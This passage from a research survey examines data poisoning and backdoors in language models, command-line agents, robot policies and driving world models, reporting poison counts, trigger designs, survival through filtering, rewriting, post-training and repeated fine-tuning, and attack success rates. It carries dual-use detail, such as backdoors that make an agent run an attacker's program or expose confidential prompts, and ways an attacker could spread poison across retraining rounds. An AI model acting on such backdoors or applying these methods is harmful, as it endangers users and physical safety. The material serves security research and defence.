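Even that figure may be too high. The researchers simulated the attack by replacing comments in stored copies of pages rather than posting on real websites, where spam filters or moderators might have blocked the comments. They also counted every page that showed comments, although in a larger sample fewer than a quarter of such pages let people comment without an account. But an attacker could raise the figure by targeting pages likely to pass the training-data filters. The figure would also vary with each company's filters.

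The filters keep or discard whole pages, so they mostly remove poison by removing the page it is on. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, not much less often than pages with their original comments, which passed 7.2% of the time. Revising the planted text in response to the filters' decisions did not significantly improve its pass rate. Poison placed in advertisements would not reach the archive at all, because browsers load an advertiser's text separately from the page. The researchers checked more than a million advertising slots in the archive and found no such text in any of them.

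It's also doubtful whether 250 of these pages would have the same effect as the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens for those documents. Matching the total text would take about 8,400 comments in the training set, which at the HALFLIFE rate would require over six million pages. Nobody has established whether the number of documents or the amount of poisoned text matters more.

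### When developers rewrite the data

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. The HALFLIFE study tested this step on several kinds of poison, rewriting 257 to 310 documents of each kind that had already passed the filters. Claims that one product or company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but gibberish survived in only 1.2%. At that rate, about 21,000 gibberish documents would have to reach the rewriting stage for 250 to keep their gibberish.

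Gibberish is the easiest behaviour to teach in the experiments, but it would be among the hardest to get through this kind of processing. Rewriting can also remove one part of a poisoned sample and keep the other. In documents that paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the answer survived 70% of the time and the trigger only 6.7%. Most of the surviving samples could no longer teach a backdoor, although they still contained harmful text. Wu and colleagues noted that something similar happens to image data when developers replace the original captions.

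### Order and learning rate

The effect of poisoned samples depends partly on when the model sees them during training. In their Llama fine-tuning runs, Souly and colleagues compared scattering the same poisoned samples through the data with placing them all at the beginning or all at the end. The attack worked best when the samples were scattered. When the poisoned samples came first, the clean data that followed removed most of their effect, and after 100,000 clean samples the attack success rate was near zero, however many poisoned samples the model had seen.

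When the poisoned samples came at the end, with no clean training after them, 100 worked well. But 20 failed there, even though 20 at the beginning had left some lasting effect. The model also needed fewer poisoned samples at the end of a dataset of 1,000 samples than at the end of one with 10,000. The researchers have no good explanation, but suspect that clean fine-tuning moves the weights to a point from which the behaviour is harder to learn. This effect of dataset size is an exception to their general finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters, and it did not appear in their tests on Pythia.

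The learning rate matters more. The rise from 20 to 90 poisoned samples with GPT-3.5-turbo, mentioned earlier, came from cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth. In the toy model with one weight, the number of exposures needed is roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate, so the same cut would have required about sixteen times as many samples, whereas the actual increase was 4.5-fold. Experiments on Llama showed the same tendency. A study that reports a poison count without the learning rate therefore omits a factor that can change the count several times over.

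Developers often lower the learning rate as training goes on. When Souly and colleagues did this, poisoned samples placed at the end of fine-tuning mostly failed because the last updates were small, while samples scattered throughout worked about as well as before.

### Further clean training

To see how long a backdoor lasts, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia to switch to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining on clean data. None of the clean samples directly contradicted the backdoor, but it still weakened. In one test, they trained the model on five batches of poison (5,120 samples) near the end of its original training, followed by about a thousand clean batches. The backdoor's success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so it dropped about as much between 10 and 100 batches as between 100 and 1,000.

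In the toy model, weight decay removes a fixed fraction of w at every update, which would make the backdoor disappear much faster in the long run than it really did. Real forgetting was quick at first and then slow, so it is risky to infer from a sharp early drop that a backdoor will soon be gone.

Backdoors that looked equally strong at first also faded at different speeds. The researchers compared three ways of spreading poisoned samples across batches, and all three gave nearly 100% success before clean training. One backdoor weakened faster than another at the start but was stronger after 3,000 clean batches. With only three cases, the researchers drew no conclusion about the cause, but the success rate right after poisoning is a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

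Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for the safety training that teaches chatbots to refuse harmful requests. About 100 corrective samples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in two GPT-3.5-turbo models, one backdoored with 90 poisoned samples and the other with 180. In Pythia, 2,000 corrective samples cut the rate almost to zero.

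These corrective samples didn't contain the trigger, so they were not strictly competing data. But they did discourage the output the attacker wanted, and the researchers could write them because they knew what that output was. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does may be unable to write such specific samples. The GPT-3.5-turbo result may also be unusually favourable, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small number of weights, which later fine-tuning could easily change back.

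### From pretraining to a finished chatbot

Zhang and colleagues tested persistence in a more realistic training process. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. They then applied two common stages of *post-training*, which turns a pretrained model into a chatbot: supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples of good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. Neither stage included any poison.

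Three of the four behaviours tested were still measurable at the end of training. Some models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts containing a trigger. Another backdoor made models repeat text from their prompts, which could expose confidential instructions. Poisoned documents that used no trigger changed which of two products or facts models preferred. The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably persist.

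It is unclear whether safety training erased that backdoor. Zhang and colleagues describe it as overwritten, but they did not measure how often the attack worked before post-training, because a model that has not yet learned to hold a conversation is hard to test. They also suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex behaviour. After post-training, the trigger still disrupted the models' answers, often making them incoherent, so some effect of the poison remained.

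Zhang and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for the gibberish backdoor. It clearly persisted when 0.001% of the data was poisoned, but not at 0.0001%. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, those shares are a million tokens and 100,000. Souly and colleagues needed somewhere between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens of poison to install such a backdoor. The results are compatible and suggest that a gibberish backdoor may not need much more poison to survive post-training than to be learned. However, the two studies used differently written documents, and the two amounts that Zhang and colleagues tried are a factor of ten apart.

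Preferences seem to fade more. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens made a model with 1.3 billion parameters choose the promoted company or product 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After clean supervised fine-tuning, the gap was 2.6 points. With a hundredth as much poison, the gap fell from 11.2 points to 2.3, so the amount of poison hardly mattered after fine-tuning.

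### A backdoor in an agent that runs commands

Hu and colleagues put their models through an even longer process. After pretraining, they turned each one into a command-line agent, which carries out tasks by writing commands for a computer to run. They started with supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, then applied DPO to about 9,000 pairs of answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the models attempted tasks and a program rewarded correct solutions. All of the post-training data was clean. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that would run an attacker's program on the user's machine.

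The researchers used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that the agent would come across in material related to its task, and the other was a kind of ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. The table gives results, averaged over three training runs, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned. It includes the success rate for single attempts and the best-of-32 rate, which counts a test prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works.

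| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, best of 32 | Range across runs | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, best of 32 | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If every attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the best-of-32 rate would be

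1 − (1 − p)^32.

This measure can make a rare behaviour look common, since a 2% chance per attempt would give 48%. It is reasonable for an agent that meets a trigger many times, because one harmful command may be all an attacker needs. But its results are not comparable with the success rates in most other studies, which count single responses.

The attempts in this experiment were far from independent. For the rare trigger in the largest model, a 1.8% chance per attempt would give 44% by the formula, but the measured rate was 10.5%. The successes must have been concentrated in certain prompts or training runs. A user whose requests resembled those prompts would be at much greater risk than average.

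With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's best-of-32 rate was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The clean fine-tuning taught the model the format in which the researchers tested it, which allowed the backdoor to appear, but it did not obviously strengthen the link between trigger and command. Tests on a pretrained model can therefore miss a backdoor that appears after fine-tuning.

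The wording of the poison also mattered. When Hu and colleagues poisoned the same share of the data but wrote the documents in a different style, the largest model's final rate with the ordinary trigger was 3.2% instead of 92.7%.

### Fewer poisoned documents

The much lower rates mentioned earlier, 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents and 1.4% with 2,500, came from the largest model with the rare trigger and the more effective style of document. The 1.4% rate corresponds to 14 of 1,000 test prompts, and to 0.07% of single attempts. The agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect was probably real, but it was very weak.

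This allows a rough comparison with Zhang and colleagues, who also pretrained on 100 billion tokens and used similar post-training. A gibberish backdoor survived post-training when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. With ten times as much poison, the harmful command appeared for fewer than 1% of prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt. The number of samples an attacker needs therefore depends on both the behaviour and the later training.

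Some additional runs trained smaller models on smaller datasets. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the final rate was 0.6% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model (trained on 15 billion tokens), 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model (40 billion), and 0.8% for the largest model (100 billion). The number of poisoned documents was the same each time, and their share of the training data fell steadily as the datasets grew, so neither can explain why the rate was so much higher for the middle model.

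The 20.8% is also well above the 4.0% average for models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens with about ten times as many poisoned documents. Perhaps the extra clean data weakened the backdoor, which would be evidence against the fixed-number idea for this behaviour. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because each of the additional results comes from one run and repeated runs elsewhere in the study differed widely. Several runs of one model, with the same poison in datasets of different sizes, would help decide between these explanations.

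The evidence on model size conflicts too. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors were stronger after post-training in larger models. In the experiments on planted preferences, larger models kept less of the effect, with about 40% remaining at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 1.3 billion. The results may differ because the experiments planted different behaviours. A preference between two companies affects how a model answers ordinary questions, so general fine-tuning may well change it. A backdoor has very little effect without its trigger, and a larger model may be better at keeping it separate from the rest of its behaviour.

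### Models that developers retrain repeatedly

Developers may keep updating a model for years after release. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) studied backdoored language models that users fine-tuned several times on clean data. Several rounds reduced the effectiveness of standard attacks by 50% to 70%. In one case, the success rate of a simple backdoor in a model that judged film reviews fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning on the same task. An attack that the researchers designed to last kept more than 99% of its effect, so defenders cannot rely on backdoors fading.

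Cui and colleagues also found that methods that keep a model from forgetting earlier tasks tended to preserve the backdoor. One such method is *replay*, which mixes old training samples into each new round. The replayed samples in their experiments were clean. If a developer unknowingly stored and replayed poisoned ones, the model would train on the poison again in each round.

The toy model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each round of training adds 50 new poisoned samples, each of which closes 1% of the gap between w and 1, and the round's clean data then halves w. If the developer trains only on new data, w never rises above 0.57 and ends each round at 0.28 or less. If the developer also retrains on all the old data, the fifth round contains 250 poisoned samples, which raise w to at least 0.92 before the clean data lowers it.

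If each round also brought a million clean samples, the poisoned share of the accumulated dataset would stay at about 0.005% while the poison count rose from 50 to 250. An attacker who could contribute a little data to every round of fleet learning would not need to plant all the poison at once. The halving in this example is an assumption, and Cui and colleagues did not keep adding new poison in their experiments.

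Deleting poisoned samples from the dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from them. If the developer continues training from the existing weights, that learning may fade only slowly. Retraining from scratch on the cleaned dataset would remove it, but the developer would have to repeat the entire training process.

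## What have poisoning experiments on robot arms and driving models measured?

Researchers have poisoned the training data of models that control robot arms, drive simulated cars, or predict what a car's camera will record next. These datasets were far smaller than those in the language-model experiments. Most of the robot studies used a few hundred demonstrations, so poisoning 1% of them meant changing fewer than ten.

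Most of the models in these studies are *policies*, which take in what a machine senses and output its next action. Many learned by *behavioural cloning*, which means copying the actions in demonstrations. Some attacks only had to make the machine fail, while others had to make it carry out a different task, which was much harder.

### Making a robot fail

The smallest number of poisoned episodes that worked was one, in *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026). Bühler and Schutera fine-tuned SmolVLA, a small open vision-language-action model, to place a toy brick on a black square with a low-cost arm. They used 320 clean 15-second episodes and added zero, one or three poisoned ones. In the poisoned episodes, the instruction contained a trigger word and the arm moved to a fixed pose instead of doing the task.

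When the instruction contained the trigger word, the robot succeeded in 27.8% of trials if its model was trained without poison, 6.7% with one poisoned episode and 0% with three. Without the trigger word, all three models succeeded about half the time, so the unfamiliar word alone lowered the unpoisoned model's success rate by more than 20 percentage points. With one poisoned episode, the rate was another 21 points lower, at 6 successes in 90 trials instead of 25. That difference is too large to be chance variation between trials, but Bühler and Schutera trained only one model for each poison count, so chance variation in training could have contributed.

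The model trained with three poisoned episodes moved the arm to the attacker's pose, while the model trained with one moved it much as it normally would but rarely got the brick onto the square.

The three poisoned episodes total 45 seconds of recording and contain only three distinct scenes, because the researchers made each one by repeating the first moment of a clean episode. Training ran for 40,000 updates, which would give about 370 exposures to poison even if each update used a single sample, and batches normally hold many.

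*State Backdoor* used a much larger share of a smaller dataset. The researchers recorded 100 real demonstrations for each of five tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, and poisoned 10 of them. The trigger was an unusual starting position for the arm, and the poisoned demonstrations reversed every movement. Across five types of policy, the arm failed 89.5% to 98.3% of triggered attempts. From a normal starting position, the same policies succeeded 79% to 97% of the time. The attacker needed access only to the training data, but someone would later have to put the arm in the trigger position, which the researchers suggest a maintenance technician could do.

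When those ten demonstrations contained random movements instead of reversed ones, the attack's average success against SmolVLA fell from about 90% to 71%, and the policy also became worse at its ordinary tasks. The researchers think this happened because random movements vary too much for the model to learn a consistent pattern. Shan and colleagues made Nightshade's poisoned pictures consistent for a similar reason.

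Counting every failure as a success for the attacker can be misleading, because robots often fail without any attack. *State Backdoor* also includes tests on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. On the suite with the longest tasks, one policy failed 45.7% of triggered attempts, which the paper reports as the attack success rate. But it completed only 48.3% of ordinary attempts, so it failed slightly more often without the trigger. The backdoor therefore had no visible effect on this policy, or on another that showed the same pattern.

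### Making a robot do a different task

*AttackVLA* introduced BackdoorVLA, an attack that tries to make a robot perform an entire movement sequence chosen by the attacker. The trigger combined a phrase in the instruction with an object in the scene. The researchers tested three vision-language-action models on four LIBERO suites. Each suite has about 500 demonstrations, an average of 50 per task, so the usual poison share of 4% is about 20 demonstrations. The researchers also tried 2% and 10%. The table shows how often the robot carried out the attacker's sequence, averaged over the four suites.

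| Poisoned demonstrations per suite | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10 (2%) | 61% | 51% | 28% |
| about 20 (4%) | 75% | 52% | 43% |
| about 50 (10%) | 76% | 63% | 41% |

More poison usually raised the attack's average success rate, but results on individual suites varied widely. On one suite, the attack's success against π0-fast rose from 44% to 82%, then fell to 41% as the poison increased. On the suite with the longest tasks, its success against OpenVLA rose steadily from 8% to 49%. The researchers suggest that a few poisoned demonstrations cannot cover the variety of those longer tasks. These uneven results make it hard to name a minimum number of poisoned demonstrations.

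*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* poisoned only 1% of the demonstrations, which on LIBERO is five out of 500. The researchers tested two earlier attacks, BackdoorVLA and GoBA, on four models. An attack succeeded if the robot picked up a particular object it had not been asked to move and left it standing at a place the attacker chose. Averaged over the four suites, the earlier attacks succeeded 8% to 18% of the time, depending on the attack and the model, compared with 75% to 80% for the researchers' own method.

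That method requires much more control than contributing data does. The attacker uses access to the model's parameters to adjust the trigger object's appearance, position and size, and also runs the fine-tuning. The attacker trains one adapter on clean demonstrations and another on poisoned ones, so that the many clean samples don't overwrite what the model learns from the few poisoned samples, then merges both adapters into the model.

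The study tested these components separately on one model and one suite, always with five poisoned demonstrations.

| Attack | Success at redirecting the task |
|---|---|
| GoBA | 7.6% |
| BackdoorVLA | 14.8% |
| Plain trigger object, altered training | 20.4% |
| Optimised trigger object, one shared adapter | 68.8% |
| Optimised trigger object, altered training | 86.4% |

Every row has the same number and share of poisoned samples, yet attack success varies more than tenfold. Most of the improvement came from the design of the trigger, which an attacker who controls only the data might be able to copy with access to a similar model. The comparison with the earlier attacks is not entirely even, because they started from a general-purpose model, while the new method started from one already trained extensively on clean data from the benchmark.

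The backdoor also spread to tasks that contained no poison. The five poisoned demonstrations came from five of the suite's ten tasks, but the attack succeeded in 86.4% of trials spread evenly over all ten. If it had worked only on the five poisoned tasks, its success rate could not have exceeded 50%. Further fine-tuning on clean data removed little of the backdoor. After 5,000 updates, the attack still succeeded 73.4% of the time, while the robot's success rate on ordinary tasks had fallen from 95.2% to 90.2%.

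The researchers trained one policy for a real arm on four tasks, each with 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones. The attack redirected the arm in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%). The relevant poison count is probably eight, rather than the two per task that the study reports, because all eight poisoned demonstrations taught the same policy to move the same blue cup to the same plate.

Some attacks succeed much less often on a real robot arm than in simulation. One attack in *AttackVLA*, which makes the gripper open when a visual trigger appears, worked 94% of the time against π0-fast in simulation but 20% on a real arm. BackdoorVLA did better on the real arm, with 50% success, although the real tasks were different from the simulated ones and there were fewer of them. In *State Backdoor*, two earlier attacks with visible trigger objects mostly had success rates above 80% in simulation and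 between 36% and 76% on a real arm. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in how objects look in real surroundings. The number of poisoned samples that suffices in simulation may therefore be too low for a physical trigger.

### Attacks on driving models

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, used a simple racing game in which a policy maps each frame to one of five actions. They added a small red patch to some of the frames in which the demonstrator accelerated, and left the recorded actions unchanged. When they poisoned 5% of the acceleration frames, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, the policy accelerated in about 96% of test frames with the patch and 31% without it. Ordinary driving scores barely changed. With a less noticeable patch of random noise, the policy accelerated in 80% of test frames.

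Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, attacked driving agents using the movements of other cars as the trigger. In one case, the agent's car swerved left after two cars passed it at once, one on each side. The agents were trained by *offline reinforcement learning*, in which software learns from recorded driving and a numerical reward for each action. The attacker could change the recorded situations, actions and rewards, but had no control over training.

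With 10% of the data poisoned and the simplest trigger, the agents failed to reach their destination in every triggered test. With the most complicated trigger, they failed 56% to 90% of the time, depending on the difficulty of the roads. Clean agents failed up to 23% of the time. Behavioural cloning was harder to attack on the most difficult roads, where the poisoned agent failed 31% of the time with the trigger and 35% without it. Chen and colleagues also poisoned up to 40% of the data, which strengthened the attack but made ordinary driving worse.

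The attacker contributed more data than the 10% figure includes. For every poisoned trajectory, Chen and colleagues added a similar one that showed correct driving when only part of the trigger was present, such as a single car passing. These additions cut the agents' failure rate in such situations from between 78% and 100% to at most 13%. The attacker therefore had to supply clean data to teach the agent exactly what the trigger was. This contrast between poisoned and clean trajectories resembles the one that strengthened backdoors in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues.

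*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacked a *world model*, which predicts upcoming video frames from recent ones. A separate action model uses the world model's internal representation of the future to plan the car's path. The researchers fine-tuned the world model on 28,130 short windows from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, each with four input frames and four frames to predict. In the poisoned windows, they inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the input frames and left the later frames unaltered, without the rider, so the world model learned to predict that such riders vanish.

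| Share of poisoned windows | Rider vanishes from the prediction | Planned path is unsafe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

Shuai and colleagues trained the action model only on clean driving data. It still planned unsafe paths because the world model represented the road incorrectly. The poisoning also affected similar objects. In the 5% model, a rider in blue vanished 34% of the time and a yellow bicycle 40%.

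Earlier studies attacked other parts of driving systems. Chen and colleagues describe backdoors in lane detection triggered by fixed visual patterns, and backdoors in trajectory prediction triggered by the path of another car. Other attacks use an object such as a balloon to make driving systems built on vision-language models produce dangerous instructions.

### Poison counts across the studies

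Success means something different in almost every row of this table, so the percentages in the results column are not directly comparable.

| Study | Model and setting | Training data | Poison share | Poison count | Result with trigger | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | SmolVLA, real arm | 320 clean episodes | 0.3%, 0.9% | 1, 3 episodes | Task success falls to 6.7%, 0% | Data |
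| *State Backdoor* | Five policies, real arm | 100 demonstrations per task | 10% | 10 demonstrations per task | Task fails 90–98% of the time | Data, and the arm's starting position in use |
| *AttackVLA* | Three models, simulated arm | about 500 demonstrations per suite | 2%, 4%, 10% | about 10, 20, 50 demonstrations | Robot does attacker's task 28–61%, 43–75%, 41–76% | Data; researchers chose training length partly to suit the attack |
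| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, earlier attacks | Four models, simulated arm | 500 demonstrations per suite | 1% | 5 demonstrations | Robot does attacker's task 8–18% | Data |
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, new method | Four models, simulated arm | 500 demonstrations per suite | 1% | 5 demonstrations | Robot does attacker's task 75–80% | Data and training |
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, new method | π0.5, real arm | 800 clean demonstrations | 1% | 8 demonstrations | Robot does attacker's task 57.5% | Data and training |
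| Kalra and colleagues | Small image network, racing game | unknown | 2.31% of frames | unknown | Policy accelerates in 96% of frames | Data, and the camera image in use |
| Chen and colleagues | Offline reinforcement learning, simulated car | unknown | 10–40% of trajectories | unknown | Car fails to arrive 56–100% (at 10%) | Data, including rewards |
| Shuai and colleagues | World model and action model, recorded driving | 28,130 windows | 2.5%, 5% | 1,268, 2,613 windows | Rider vanishes and path is unsafe 70%, 86% | World model's data |

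### Why these results cannot separate count from share

In each of these studies, the researchers varied the amount of poison but kept the amount of clean data constant or nearly so. The number and percentage of poisoned samples therefore rose together, and either could explain the results. Kalra and colleagues suggest that their attack depends more on the percentage of poisoned actions than on the size of the patch. But they varied the percentage within one dataset, so the number of poisoned frames would explain their results equally well.

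No published experiment on robot or driving data appears to have kept the number of poisoned samples fixed while enlarging the clean dataset, as Souly and colleagues did with language models. Bühler and Schutera say it is an open question whether a nearly constant number of poisoned samples is enough in larger robot datasets.

With so little data, the two rules also make the same prediction. They differ only when someone applies the result to a larger dataset, as Bühler and Schutera do for 22,900 episodes contributed by users of LeRobot, an open robotics platform. Their 1% share gives about 230 poisoned episodes. If the number were fixed, three would be enough. Their experiment is compatible with both answers, although they differ by a factor of 77.

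BackdoorVLA redirected OpenVLA about 11% of the time with five poisoned demonstrations in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, and 61% of the time with about ten in *AttackVLA*. A threshold between five and ten could explain the difference, but so could the studies' different trigger objects, target tasks and definitions of success. The datasets were the same size, so the comparison can't show whether larger datasets require more poisoned demonstrations.

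Even within a single study, differences in the amount of poison can distort comparisons between attacks. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) compares new attacks on SmolVLA with four earlier ones, using a 20% poisoning rate for *State Backdoor* and one other earlier attack, and 2% for the remaining two. The 2% rate comes from the original studies, but 20% is twice the rate that *State Backdoor* mainly used. Any ranking of the four earlier attacks would therefore partly reflect a tenfold difference in poison.

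The poisoned share in these studies also excludes earlier training data. SmolVLA, OpenVLA and the π models had learned from other data before fine-tuning. In the experiment by Bühler and Schutera, three poisoned episodes were 0.9% of the fine-tuning set, but they would be a much smaller share of all the data the model was trained on. As with the Nightshade updates to image generators, the result doesn't show what would happen if an attacker mixed the same poison into the original training data.

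*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* compared the updates that clean and poisoned robot demonstrations produced when both trained the same adapter. The updates pointed in opposing directions 68% of the time, but the conflict was mild. The cosine of the angle between them averaged −0.10, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. In the toy model with one weight, clean samples without the trigger had no effect on the backdoor. Here they seem to weaken it, perhaps because the clean and poisoned demonstrations have the same instructions and nearly the same scenes but different movements. A larger clean dataset might then require more poison.

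Some driving triggers also occur naturally. Chen and colleagues searched recordings of American traffic from 2005 and 2006 for their trigger, two cars passing a third simultaneously, and found it in 0.13% of passing events. They consider this rare enough to hide a backdoor. But at that rate, a dataset with a million passing events would contain about 1,300 clean examples of the trigger with a normal response, and one with ten million would contain 13,000. Because these examples compete with the poisoned ones and increase with the size of the dataset, the attacker would need to poison a roughly constant share of it, according to the toy model. An invented word in a robot's instructions would have almost no competing clean examples.

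*AttackVLA* reports some evidence that invented phrases are easier to teach a model as triggers than objects are. A phrase alone redirected the robot 67% of the time on average, an object alone 46%, and the two together 58%. The researchers attribute the lower rate for the combination than for the phrase alone to interference between language and vision. They did not test whether the phrase would keep its advantage in a larger dataset.

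### Overlapping frames and repeated exposures

Neighbouring frames in driving data are related, whereas text documents are largely separate, so the poison count in a driving study can differ several-fold depending on the unit counted. Shuai and colleagues published enough detail to count their poison in five ways.

| What is counted | 2.5% setting | 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Separate edited clips (estimate) | 186 | 375 |
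| Edited frames | 744 | 1,500 |
| Training windows with edited frames | 1,268 | 2,613 |
| Poisoned windows drawn in each pass | 853 | 1,707 |
| Exposures over 20 passes | 17,060 | 34,140 |

The first row assumes that the edited frames came in runs of four, as in an example the researchers show. There are more poisoned windows than edited frames because the windows overlap. If each window starts one frame after the last, a run of four edited frames falls at least partly within the visible half of seven windows. At that rate, 186 runs would produce 1,302 poisoned windows and 375 runs would produce 2,625, both close to the published numbers. The 2,613 poisoned windows in the 5% setting therefore probably came from fewer than 400 separate scenes.

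The poisoning percentage depends on which total is used. The 1,707 poisoned windows drawn in each pass are 5% of about 34,100, roughly the number of training and validation windows combined, but 6.1% of the 28,130 training windows alone.

Robot studies repeat their few demonstrations many times during training. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, the earlier attacks on one model used 50,000 training updates with eight samples each, or 400,000 samples in all. If 1% of those came from the five poisoned demonstrations, the model trained on about 4,000 poisoned samples, or 800 per demonstration. That is sixteen times as many exposures as Souly and colleagues' language models had to their 250 poisoned documents, though each robot sample covered a short stretch of movement rather than a whole episode.

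More exposures to poisoned samples don't always strengthen a backdoor. In *AttackVLA*, the attack's success rate rose early in training and then declined. The researchers think long training reinforced what the model had learned from clean data and weakened the effect of the poison. They chose how long to train each model based partly on these results, a choice that an attacker who controlled only the data could not make.

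### When the output is a movement

A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, while many robot policies output continuous values, such as joint angles. This changes what a weak backdoor does. Suppose a policy can't yet distinguish triggered scenes from clean ones. Among scenes that look alike to it, a fraction q comes from poisoned demonstrations with action b, and the rest come from clean ones with action a. If training minimises the squared error, the best single output is the average:

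(1 − q)a + qb.

When the poison reverses every movement, as in *State Backdoor*, b is −a and the average is (1 − 2q)a. With q at 10%, the arm would move in the correct direction but only 80% as far. If training minimises the absolute error instead, the best output is the median, so the policy would still make the clean movement if q were below one half. A policy that chooses the most likely action from a list would also choose the clean action if the poison were in the minority.

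The π0 and SmolVLA models use a third method, flow matching, which learns to turn random noise into movements. It can reproduce both actions about as often as each appears in the data. Once any of these policies learns to recognise the trigger, q approaches 1 for triggered scenes and the policy produces the attacker's action.

The design of the trigger seems to have mattered more than the form of the model's output. The new method in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* redirected OpenVLA, which chooses actions from a list, 75% of the time, and three models with continuous outputs 78% to 80% of the time.

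Continuous movements make it easier to cause failure. A slight change in a language model's probabilities usually leaves its answer the same, whereas a gripper that is a centimetre off may miss an object every time. That could be why a single poisoned episode was so damaging in Bühler and Schutera's experiment. With it, the arm's predicted movements were about as close to the recorded ones as without it, but the robot completed the task far less often.

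### Keeping control over many steps

A robot works in a *closed loop*: each action changes what its cameras see next, and the policy chooses its next action from the new view. To redirect a task, the backdoor has to keep working until the robot finishes. If the task has k stages, and the attack succeeds at each with an independent probability p, its overall chance of success is

p^k.

If a task has five independent stages that must all succeed, a 90% chance of success at each stage gives a 59% chance of completing the task, while a 60% chance at each gives only 8%. Causing failure is much easier because one failed stage is enough. If the trigger gave each stage a 20% chance of failing, the whole task would fail 67% of the time.

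*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* divides its target task into five stages: approaching the object, grasping it, lifting it, releasing it and leaving it stable. With five poisoned demonstrations, even the earlier attacks almost always made the robot approach the attacker's object, but they lost control in later stages. For one model, the share of trials still on course fell by 50 percentage points between lifting and releasing with GoBA, and by 45 points between releasing and stable placement with BackdoorVLA. Measuring only the approach would have made both attacks look almost perfect.

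On one LIBERO suite, GoBA made the robot fail its assigned task 94% of the time but complete the attacker's task only 36% of the time, with the same five poisoned demonstrations. The number of demonstrations needed to backdoor a robot therefore depends on what the attacker wants the robot to do.

Tests in which a model's outputs don't control a robot or car can overstate or understate an attack's effect. Shuai and colleagues scored predicted paths without using them to steer a car. On a road, the system would soon make another prediction, with the rider closer, and one correct prediction might give the car time to brake. If the attack worked 86% of the time and each prediction were independent, it would work three times in a row only 64% of the time. Successive predictions would probably be similar, so the true figure could be higher.

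In the racing game, the damage depended heavily on when the red patch appeared. Kalra and colleagues allowed an attacker to show the patch in only 100 frames of each drive. When they chose the frames at random, the average score fell only from 833 to 795, even though the patch almost always made the policy accelerate. On a straight road, accelerating does little harm. They then showed the patch only when the policy strongly favored another action, such as turning. The average score fell to −4,732, although it varied widely between drives. Both tests used the same training data and poison.

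## How do driving and robot training pipelines give rare scenarios extra weight?

Most of what cars and robots record is routine, but safety depends on the rare events. If developers trained on the logs unchanged, routine clips would account for nearly all the updates. Developers therefore often *upweight* rare clips, giving them more influence in training by sampling them more often or multiplying their loss.

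### How rare are these scenarios?

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from the robotaxi company Waymo for unusual and difficult scenes. Software picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving roughly 0.03% of the original miles. The remaining scenes include debris on the road, cars cutting in, and complicated junctions and construction zones.

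Broader definitions of "rare" give much larger percentages. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) uses nuScenes as its reference and counts conditions as rare if they fall outside the most common ones, which together make up 80% of the data. Daytime scenes are 88% of the total, so all night driving, the other 12%, counts as rare. That share is 400 times Waymo's figure.

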